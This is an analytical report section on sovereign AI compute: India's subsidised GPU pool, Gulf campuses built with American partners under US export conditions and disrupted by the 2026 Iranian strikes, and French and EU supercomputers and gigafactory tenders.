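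In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions says that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose. He also says that more than 60 per cent of start-ups requesting access want chips for inference. A start-up that runs a chatbot needs chips every day for as long as it has customers, so a cheap but temporary allocation is of limited use.

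Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development organisation at the Indian Institute of Science, complained to Singh that many of the chips are better suited to inference than to training frontier models. In IndiaAI's table, however, 72 per cent of the listed chips are H100s, H200s or B200s, all of which are suitable for training. A bigger obstacle may be that the chips are spread among fourteen suppliers, eight of which have fewer than 1,300 each. Yotta has 17,408, but few of the others could provide a cluster as large as Sarvam's.

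### Compute or data

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India should spend any additional money on language data, because governments should subsidise what the market will not provide. Computing power gets cheaper every year without India's help, while good Indian-language data is becoming scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web, the last fluent speakers of some languages are dying, and privacy rules are making data more costly to collect. Sahdev would keep the existing subsidies and use the additional money to record speakers and scan court records, radio archives and university theses.

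In July 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, defended the expansion of compute, telling industry leaders it was "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). He also welcomed their proposal for data trusts, which would hold datasets for particular industries and control their use, and suggested a pilot in Hyderabad. The mission already has a platform for sharing datasets, AIKosh. The government has argued more broadly, in a Press Information Bureau text from February 2026, that a few corporations control advanced AI infrastructure in many countries and so shape who gets to innovate. Shared compute is meant to prevent this in India.

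This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the market will provide, because a start-up that cannot afford chips this year gains little from the prospect of cheaper ones in 2030. But it supports helping people pay for chips, and does not explain why the programme should add more when many of the chips already on its list have no subsidised users.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a model of how the two kinds of spending interact. They rate a country's data capacity, *D*, and compute capacity, *C*, from 0 to 1. Its control over AI models depends partly on direct spending on models and partly on the product θ*DC*, where θ measures how much data and compute reinforce each other. Their overall index of sovereignty is a weighted sum of data, compute, models and "norms", meaning how well AI reflects local languages and values. As long as control over models is below its maximum,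 a small increase in compute capacity raises the index by

*w*<sub>C</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>θ*D*

for each unit, where *w*<sub>C</sub> and *w*<sub>M</sub> are the weights on compute and models. For data, the equivalent is *w*<sub>D</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>θ*C*. Compute is therefore worth more when a country has plenty of data, and data is worth more when it has plenty of compute.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25, θ is 0.5, and a country has a compute capacity of 0.6 and a data capacity of 0.2. An extra unit of data capacity would be worth 0.325 and an extra unit of compute 0.275. These numbers are illustrative, and the best use of the next rupee also depends on how much of each capacity it buys. Still, the model supports Sahdev's conclusion for a country with spare chips and little data, and the opposite conclusion for one with large archives and no chips to train on.

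Sahdev's other objection, that chips bought now will be scrap within a decade, applied less to the original scheme, in which private companies owned the hardware and bore the loss. It applies more to the five-year purchases, because the government could be paying today's price for time on outdated chips in the final year.

### The private campuses

The public programme is small compared with what companies have announced. Yotta alone plans to spend $7.5 billion on 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. That is more than twice as many chips as IndiaAI lists in total. Other projects are measured in gigawatts. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel as partners. Reliance is planning gigawatt-scale data centres in Jamnagar, where it is also working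 with Google on a cloud region. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to rent 100 megawatts from Tata Consultancy Services' data centre business, and may expand to a gigawatt. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips would have about twenty times the computing power of the public pool.

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. India's data centres, including those that do no AI work, had a total capacity of about 1,575 megawatts in August 2026, according to Indiablooms' *Minister reveals India’s data centre capacity explodes* (2026). Official projections put their power demand at 17 gigawatts by 2031–32. In Business Today's *India's AI ambitions need more than data centres and GPUs* (2026), Jay Chandan named high capital costs, limited power and dependence on foreign chips as the main obstacles. Chandan runs Gorilla Technology, a London company that is expanding its partnership with Yotta.

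The public pool and the campuses are alike in where the chips stand and who designed them, but differ in who operates them.

| | Location | Operator | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI's pool | India | About three-quarters Indian, most of the rest American | American |
| Yotta's planned Delhi cluster | India | Indian | American |
| Tata's data centres for OpenAI | India | Indian landlord, American tenant | Probably American |
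| Google's Visakhapatnam hub | India | American | American |

American cloud companies provide nearly 23 per cent of the 45,081 chips in IndiaAI's table, though this is easy to miss because the official suppliers are companies registered in India. Two of these suppliers, Ishan Infotech and Sify, resell Google Cloud and account for 9,056 chips. Four more offer a total of 1,200 Amazon chips, which Amazon normally rents out through its own cloud. If the US government ordered Google and Amazon to stop serving an Indian ministry, the ministry could immediately lose access to these chips, while Yotta's would keep running.

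The Indian government's claim on the pool is mostly contractual. The original agreements last 36 months and can be extended by 12, after which the companies have no further obligations to the programme. Buying five years' computing time would give the state a longer claim. Owning the machines would too, but the one it has ordered for Delhi is equivalent to only about 2 per cent of the pool.

American companies designed every chip in IndiaAI's table, and Nvidia accounts for 82 per cent of them. In a dispute over export licences, India could therefore keep its existing chips but would struggle to replace them. IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, wants an Indian-designed GPU within two years. Even if India succeeds, the most advanced chips would probably still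 have to be made abroad, as Nvidia's are.

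## Gulf campuses built with American partners

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). Equipped with Blackwell chips, the campuses would have roughly 8 to 10 million H100-equivalents, or 40 to 50 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Whereas India's public pool is meant to give local start-ups and researchers cheap access, the Gulf campuses are aimed more at large customers, many of them American. They depend on American companies for chips and often for operation. Because the chips need US export approval, each project also depends on a deal between governments.

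### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The site would cover ten square miles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's backers include Microsoft and Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign wealth fund.

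The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster priced at $30 billion. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. Public accounts are less clear about who owns the land and the chips. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, built the first buildings, but US export rules allow either G42 or Oracle to receive the chips. The arrangement resembles Tata's deal with OpenAI in India, with a local landlord and American tenants.

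The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and agreed to tighten checks on customers' identities. An Emirati ministry or bank could still use the cluster as a customer of one of these companies. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects Stargate UAE to have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. The campus is also meant to serve customers abroad, since nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of it.

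None of this capacity appears to have been in service by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was moving on to commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling systems. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the same on 8 December and added that Khazna would soon deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

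With Blackwell chips, the two Abu Dhabi buildings would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 if growth continued at its recent rate. At full capacity, including the remaining 4.8 gigawatts, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

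Abu Dhabi's government already uses a much smaller system, the Sovereign AI Cloud, which runs on Oracle's platform. Its roughly 4,000 Blackwell chips have about as much computing power as 9,000 H100s, less than a twentieth of what the first two campus buildings could hold. The emirate controls where its data is stored, but Oracle, as an American company, would have to obey a US order to withdraw its software and support. How long the cloud then kept working would depend on whether Abu Dhabi's staff could run it without Oracle's engineers.

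### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025. The company aims to build 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Official figures put the capacity of all Saudi data centres at 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021. Humain's 2030 target is about four times the 2026 national total.

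Humain's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Its largest chip deal, with Nvidia, is for up to 600,000 GPUs, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS.

More detailed plans are much smaller. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, which it estimated at 27,000 GPUs. Installation was to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue in 2027 with Nvidia's next generation of chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer.

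These figures imply about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 600,000 GPUs would draw almost 1.9 gigawatts, so the full Nvidia deal alone would meet Humain's 2030 target. The October expansion covers less than 5 per cent of that capacity.

Humain was also serving customers with some AMD chips by September, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). A joint venture of Humain, AMD and Cisco plans to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and to reach as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030. Buying from AMD makes Humain less dependent on Nvidia's prices and delivery schedule, but AMD is subject to the same US export controls.

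Most other Saudi capacity is still being built or planned. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Amazon has committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh. In August, its Saudi cloud project was still due to open in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

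Humain also needs more money than the Saudi state now wants to provide. An adviser quoted by Hancock says the Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on the fund. Humain hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and is trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. A listing in 2029 would come before most of the construction spending.

Finding customers is another difficulty. Humain plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom, so it would in effect be funding some of its own customers.

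### The conditions on American chips

The UAE's terms are better documented because the US government published them in a July 2026 regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The regulation moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category of close partners that can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. However, the United States kept a special licence requirement for the UAE on advanced AI chips and exempted only certain recipients.

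| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | None stated |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Yes, but US officials intend to review applications favourably | None stated |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless they obtain approval | None stated |

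An exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are approved. G42 therefore cannot import chips under its own exemption and pass them to an Emirati company that lacks one. Companies can apply to join the list, and the US commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Officials this senior are likely to consider diplomacy as well as the applicant's security record.

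The most demanding term requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. Hancock, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. If the sale went ahead, the campus would remain on UAE territory, but the country's leading AI company would become American. The US government would then have direct legal authority over the campus's local landlord as well as over OpenAI and Oracle.

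The exemptions also leave the limits on Chinese use in place. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that chips bound for any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, even in the UAE. So do chips for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if the supplier has reason to know that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added restrictions on chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

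Other terms come from press reports and official summaries. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* puts the reported quota at 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42, and cites the UAE's ambassador in Washington as saying that the first batch arrived in May 2026. The July regulation contains no such quota. Deliveries at that rate would fill the 5-gigawatt campus in just over three years, assuming the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU implied by Humain's figures.

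In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. This commitment could greatly reduce the UAE's relative gain. If the UAE finances an additional gigawatt in Texas for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, its share of world capacity still rises, but so does American capacity.

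MGX, the state-backed investment fund in the table, is a founding partner in the US Stargate project. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Its favourable treatment under the US export rule has drawn criticism because it invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The timing does not prove that the investment influenced the rule, which cites military cooperation, including the UAE's role in the American campaign against Iran.

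Saudi Arabia has no equivalent status, so Humain still needs licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute and the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. Saudi Arabia may therefore face the same choice between keeping control of the company and having dependable access to chips.

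### The Iranian strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged three AWS data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) also mentions attacks on Oracle data centres and describes the sites as non-AI facilities. The attacks therefore hit ordinary cloud services rather than the large AI clusters, most of which were still under construction.

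The damage disrupted banking, payments and consumer services across a region of 50 million people, according to CSIS, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Cloud companies usually spread a region's services over several buildings so that customers can keep working if one building has a fire or loses power. This offers much less protection when an attacker can hit two buildings in the same country. The Straits Times reported that AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the damage.

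Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the site to Reuters. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

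The UAE began to revise its plans soon afterwards. Sources told Reuters that the first phase would go ahead with added protection, while the rest of the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that its details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would delay construction.

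Few investors left. Brookfield Asset Management confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and Humain said its timetable was unchanged. American hyperscalers were more cautious. Soliman found in May that they had mostly stayed silent about their plans and some were waiting to see how the war ended.

### Whether the war exposed a basic weakness

Farsakh, in the CSIS analysis, argues that the war undermined the premise of the partnership, because Gulf states had expected their ties with Washington to protect them and those ties instead helped to make them targets. He writes that AWS systems hosting Gulf banking and public services also processed targeting data for American military operations, and that Gulf governments had little say in the decisions that led to the war. On this view, a state that relies on an American operator is exposed to attack by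 America's enemies as well as to American orders.

Farsakh supports this by comparing the Gulf states. The UAE had aligned itself most closely with the United States and Israel, and he argues that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely because they had kept more distance. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a few countries, which also differ in geography and available targets. For instance, Amazon's Saudi cloud region had not yet opened, so Iran could not have disrupted it in the same way.

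Soliman thinks the strikes failed to achieve their purpose, because the Gulf still has the capital, energy and location that made it attractive. He points to Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under the threat of invasion, and to Ukraine's defence companies, which have grown during a war. He also cites the performance of air defences. By 6 May, 150 of 2,201 Iranian ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones had hit something, so defences or technical failures had stopped about 95 per cent of them.

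That rate is less reassuring for a single valuable site. If each drone independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit is 40 per cent with ten drones (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) and 92 per cent with fifty. A campus could have stronger defences than the average target, and one hit would not necessarily disable it. But a few hits on cooling or power equipment would be enough to interrupt the service, so the defenders have to stop nearly every drone.

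Events since the spring mostly support Soliman's prediction that construction would continue. G42 finished its first two buildings, Humain put AMD chips into service, and the United States gave the UAE easier access to chips. Farsakh expected Gulf states to seek more strategic autonomy while maintaining their economic ties, but the UAE has so far done the opposite. Its ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it", and G42 is now considering American ownership.

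The UAE's redesign nevertheless confirms that the original plan was vulnerable, because a single five-gigawatt campus was an obvious target. A dispersed network could serve many users well but would be less suitable for very large training runs, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances. This drawback matters less if most customers want inference, as Soliman expects.

### Energy, money and speed as bargaining power

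Soliman describes Gulf energy as the cheapest and most abundant in the world. But Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who finds that the UAE has higher energy costs than the United States, as well as a difficult climate and a small local workforce. Abundant oil and gas do not guarantee cheap electricity for a data centre, which must also pay for power plants, transmission and desert cooling. The Epoch AI piece expresses doubt that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres.

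The region's location is also a modest advantage. By Soliman's figures, a signal's round trip between the Gulf and South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States. The difference could be noticeable in a voice conversation, but it hardly matters when a reasoning model computes for half a minute before answering.

Money is a stronger source of influence. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar together hold more than $5 trillion, and Epoch AI suggests that companies may plan data centres in the Gulf partly to win over these investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo of the "truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East", which he put at $100 billion or more. He decided to seek some of it despite reservations about enriching "dictators".

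But the largest AI companies could manage without Gulf money. Epoch AI estimates that the region invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while worldwide capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. The Gulf's share would be a few per cent, and would mostly help developers and start-ups that, unlike Google or Microsoft, cannot pay for their own expansion. The war has also reduced the oil income that supports these funds, and both Humain and G42 are now looking for outside capital.

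The governments' ability to build quickly is harder to judge. Khazna completed the first two campus buildings about nineteen months after the unveiling, despite a war. A ruler who wants a project built can bring together land, permits and power without a long public dispute. But the first 200 megawatts were supposed to come online in 2026, and commissioning was only starting in December. The UAE has not yet shown that it can add a gigawatt or more at this pace, especially if it has to put buildings underground.

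Together, these advantages have given the UAE access to chips on terms that few countries outside the main American alliances enjoy, but not much freedom to refuse American demands. The UAE has weakened its bargaining position by agreeing to cut its AI ties with the only other supplier state. It could threaten to withhold future investment, but the money it has already put into half-built American data centres would be hard to withdraw. The United States could stop the next shipment of chips much more easily. MGX can invest elsewhere, as it is doing in France, but that would not replace the chips.

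### Control within the Gulf states

Any independence these projects provide will belong mainly to the ruling families. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology, and advises the president on national security. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain. Neither country has an elected legislature that could block a project. In each, the same small group can direct the AI company, the regulators and the security services.

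More computing power could improve hospitals and schools in these countries, but it could also help the authorities monitor critics, and few domestic institutions could stop that surveillance. American operators might refuse to support such surveillance on Stargate UAE. Emirati citizens would then depend on the policies of OpenAI, Oracle and the US government, none of which is accountable to them.

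## French and European supercomputers and private campuses

France's AI compute projects fall into three groups: state-owned supercomputers, campuses that mostly foreign investors have promised to build, and a data centre that the French model developer Mistral is equipping with borrowed money. France also helps pay for shared European machines, and French companies sell cloud services that run on Google and Microsoft software. American companies designed nearly all the AI chips in these projects, but the operators vary widely.

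### The public supercomputers

GENCI, a company owned by the French state and public research bodies, buys the national supercomputers, and public research centres run them. Jean Zay, at Orsay near Paris, is the one best suited to AI. An extension opened in 2025 added 1,456 Nvidia H100s to its older chips. Researchers can use it for free if they publish their results. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 of Jean Zay's earlier chips.

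Adastra, in Montpellier, has 1,352 AMD chips of an older type, designed largely for scientific simulation, and 112 newer ones. Together they have about as much AI computing power as 600 H100s.

Alice Recoque will be far larger. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives its arrival date as 2027 and describes it as Europe's second exascale system, after JUPITER in Germany. It will use AMD chips, and the CEA, France's atomic energy agency, will run it at a site south of Paris. The EU will pay up to half of the budget of about €550 million, and France, the Netherlands and Greece will cover the rest.

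An exascale supercomputer performs at least one exaflop at the high precision that physicists need for simulations, which is the precision used in supercomputer rankings. An H100 is about fifteen times slower at that precision than at the one common in AI training, so an exascale machine is equivalent to far more than the roughly 1,000 H100s needed for one exaflop of AI training. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put JUPITER at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, so it would perform roughly 24 exaflops on AI work. Alice Recoque should have similar capacity, which would make it more than ten times as powerful as Jean Zay and Adastra together.

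France's public supercomputers mostly run jobs from a queue. This suits a researcher who needs 200 chips for two weeks and can wait for them, but not a ministry's public chatbot, which has to answer at once. The machines are therefore more useful for research than for keeping AI services running during a dispute with a supplier.

### The €109 billion of private pledges

President Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The total combined separate pledges from companies and investment funds, each with its own timetable. The Emirati campus backed by MGX accounted for €30–50 billion, and the Canadian investor Brookfield pledged €20 billion. These two foreign sources alone made up 46 to 64 per cent of the total, and the full foreign share is higher because Amazon and other American companies also made pledges.

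France's main attraction is its electricity. The country exported a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, mostly thanks to its nuclear power stations. A one-gigawatt campus running all year would use about 9 terawatt-hours, so the exports could in principle have supplied ten such campuses. But each campus would still need a grid connection, and the surplus is smaller on cold winter evenings.

In May 2025 MGX, Mistral, Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance presented plans for the Emirati-backed campus, the largest French project. It would be at Fouju, south-east of Paris, and eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts. The first phase would cost €8.5 billion, or 17 to 28 per cent of the Emirati pledge. The partners planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open the campus in 2028.

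Some of the pledged money will not buy chips. Brookfield owns Data4, which builds data centres and rents space to tenants who normally bring their own servers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a European Commission assessment which found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease such new space, largely because their contracts give the builder a faster return. An American company could therefore end up operating a campus built with Canadian money and powered by French electricity.

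### Mistral's data centre

Mistral raised $830 million of debt in late March 2026 to install nearly 14,000 Nvidia chips in a new data centre south of Paris, according to 10fconsortium's *Sorting for Sovereignty*. That is less than 1 per cent of the €109 billion, but lenders have actually agreed to provide it.

The loan comes to about $59,000 per chip. If the chips are from the Blackwell generation, each equivalent to 2.3 H100s, the site will have about 32,000 H100-equivalents. This is about a third more than JUPITER and 22 times as much as the H100s in Jean Zay. It would have been 0.16 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

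Mistral called the data centre part of "an independent AI stack" for Europe. The description fits the operator and the models, since Mistral trains its own models and publishes the parameters of many of them. No American cloud company could close its account. But Mistral would still depend on an American company for the next generation of chips.

Mistral also needs enough customers to repay its debt. Before interest, electricity and staff, repaying the $830 million over five years would cost $166 million a year, or about $1.35 per chip-hour if the chips were busy all the time (123 million hours a year). If they were busy half the time, it would cost $2.70 per hour used. Mistral will therefore have to fill most of its chips with paying work, whereas researchers can get free time on Jean Zay for projects with no commercial value.

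### How EuroHPC pools money and machine time

Few European countries could justify buying an exascale computer alone. EuroHPC, formally the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, lets the EU and participating states buy one together. The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. EuroHPC divides the machine's time in proportion to what each paid. Scientists from any member state can apply for the EU's share, even if their government contributed nothing to that machine.

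EuroHPC has also selected 19 "AI Factories" (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). Each combines a new or upgraded supercomputer with staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC chose the sites in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025, from proposals by governments willing to share the cost. Start-ups and small companies can use the machines free of charge for research and development. France's AI Factory will be built around Alice Recoque, which is not yet in place.

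### The gigafactories

The next step is meant to be much bigger and mostly privately funded. In February 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion for five "gigafactories". The plan has since grown to as many as seven sites and more than €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

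EuroHPC opened bidding on 30 July 2026. Press reports described sites with at least 100,000 chips each, but the tender requires far fewer at first.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity in the first phase (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payments for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
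| Maximum EU payments for the expansion | €400 million | €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

Together, the seven sites would start with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to at least 600,000. The expanded sites would need at least 930 megawatts, slightly less than the Stargate UAE cluster. Bidders may build more, but the EU's payments would not rise. If its chips are Blackwells, Mistral's data centre would already be large enough for the first phase of a medium site.

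Each winning consortium must finance, build and run its own site, and the EU and national governments will buy computing time there for five years from its opening. India is moving to a similar arrangement for its latest 10,000 chips. About half of the European purchase will be for managed tools for building and training models, and the rest for ready-made AI services that a small company or town hall could use without its own engineers.

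The tender slightly reduces the risk, which India also faces, of overpaying for old chips, because prices in the second phase, adjusted for chip performance, must be no higher than in the original bid. That cap could still be well above the market rate by then, so governments will have to rely on competition between bidders to get lower prices.

EU payments also cannot exceed 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To collect the full €1 billion for a large site, a consortium would therefore have to buy €5.9 billion of equipment. Yet EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory needs a total investment of "at least" €4–5 billion. If a consortium spent €5 billion entirely on equipment, the EU could pay at most €850 million.

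#### Choosing the sites

Consortia propose the locations. EuroHPC ranks the bids with help from independent experts, then offers contracts from the top of each list until the budget runs out. Each bid needs the support of one or more governments, which together must pay at least as much as the EU. National budgets will therefore affect where the sites are built almost as much as engineering does.

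According to Le Monde Informatique, France has offered to be a host and plans to contribute €100 million. That is the minimum for the first phase of a medium site. A large site would need another €100 million, from France or from partner countries. The rules allow a consortium to spread its project over several countries, with one site in each, as long as one of the sites eventually reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. The EU would then divide its payments in proportion to the number of chips at each site. If a French site had 40,000 and a Belgian one 10,000, the French site would receive four-fifths of the money.

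#### Delays and unsecured money

Bidding was originally due to close on 12 November 2026. The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December, and on 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. Bidders who had already submitted documents had to resubmit them.

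Winners have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open. The Commission was aiming for mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). A medium site that signed in the summer of 2027 and took all the time allowed would open around the end of 2028. If world capacity kept growing at its recent rate, the first phase of all seven gigafactories together would make up well under 0.1 per cent of the total by then.

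The expansion is less certain. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase from its current budget, which ends in 2027. The remaining €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget, which member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree on. If they cut that funding, Europe could be left with seven sites of roughly JUPITER's size or somewhat larger.

#### American customers and American chips

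Each consortium must appoint a European-controlled coordinator, staff working in the EU must carry out the critical operations, and the operating data must stay in the EU. But the tender exempts "anchor customers", large clients such as hyperscalers whose long contracts make a project financially viable, from many of these conditions. They may run their part of the site as they choose, but they must still screen end users.

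Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory are probably the ones whose dominance the project is meant to reduce. Without them, however, the gigafactory may sit empty. India's experience suggests that a government can add chips faster than local users take them up, and an American tenant would at least cover the running costs while European demand grows. Bidders must show how they will broaden their customer base over time. The main danger is that a consortium with one very large tenant will have little reason to do so, especially once its five years of public payments end.

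If the US government ordered an American tenant to stop its service, the local landlord could not keep it running, just as Tata could not at its data centre for OpenAI in India. The European coordinator could, however, offer an affected ministry any free chips in the coordinator's own part of the building.

The gigafactories' chips will be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States (CDE Almería, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*), but these letters are not export licences. The January 2026 law behind the gigafactories also excludes "high-risk vendors" from their supply chains (Open Future, *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation*, 2026). European governments have mostly applied that label to Chinese companies such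 as Huawei, so the law is likely to exclude the only large alternative to American chips.

The tender encourages European chips by the second phase but does not require them. France's SiPearl, the best-known European candidate, designs general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips but cannot replace them. The deadline for European software is firmer, and bidders are expected to have a European-controlled system for running the site within four years of its opening, probably by 2032.

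### Whether a member state could use the pool in a crisis

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which governs EuroHPC, lets the Commission request direct access to the supercomputers for emergencies and crisis management, or for cases it considers essential to the EU's security and defence. Member states have no general right to take over a machine in an emergency, so a country that had lost its American cloud services would have to persuade the Commission to act for it, unless its own share of machine time was enough.

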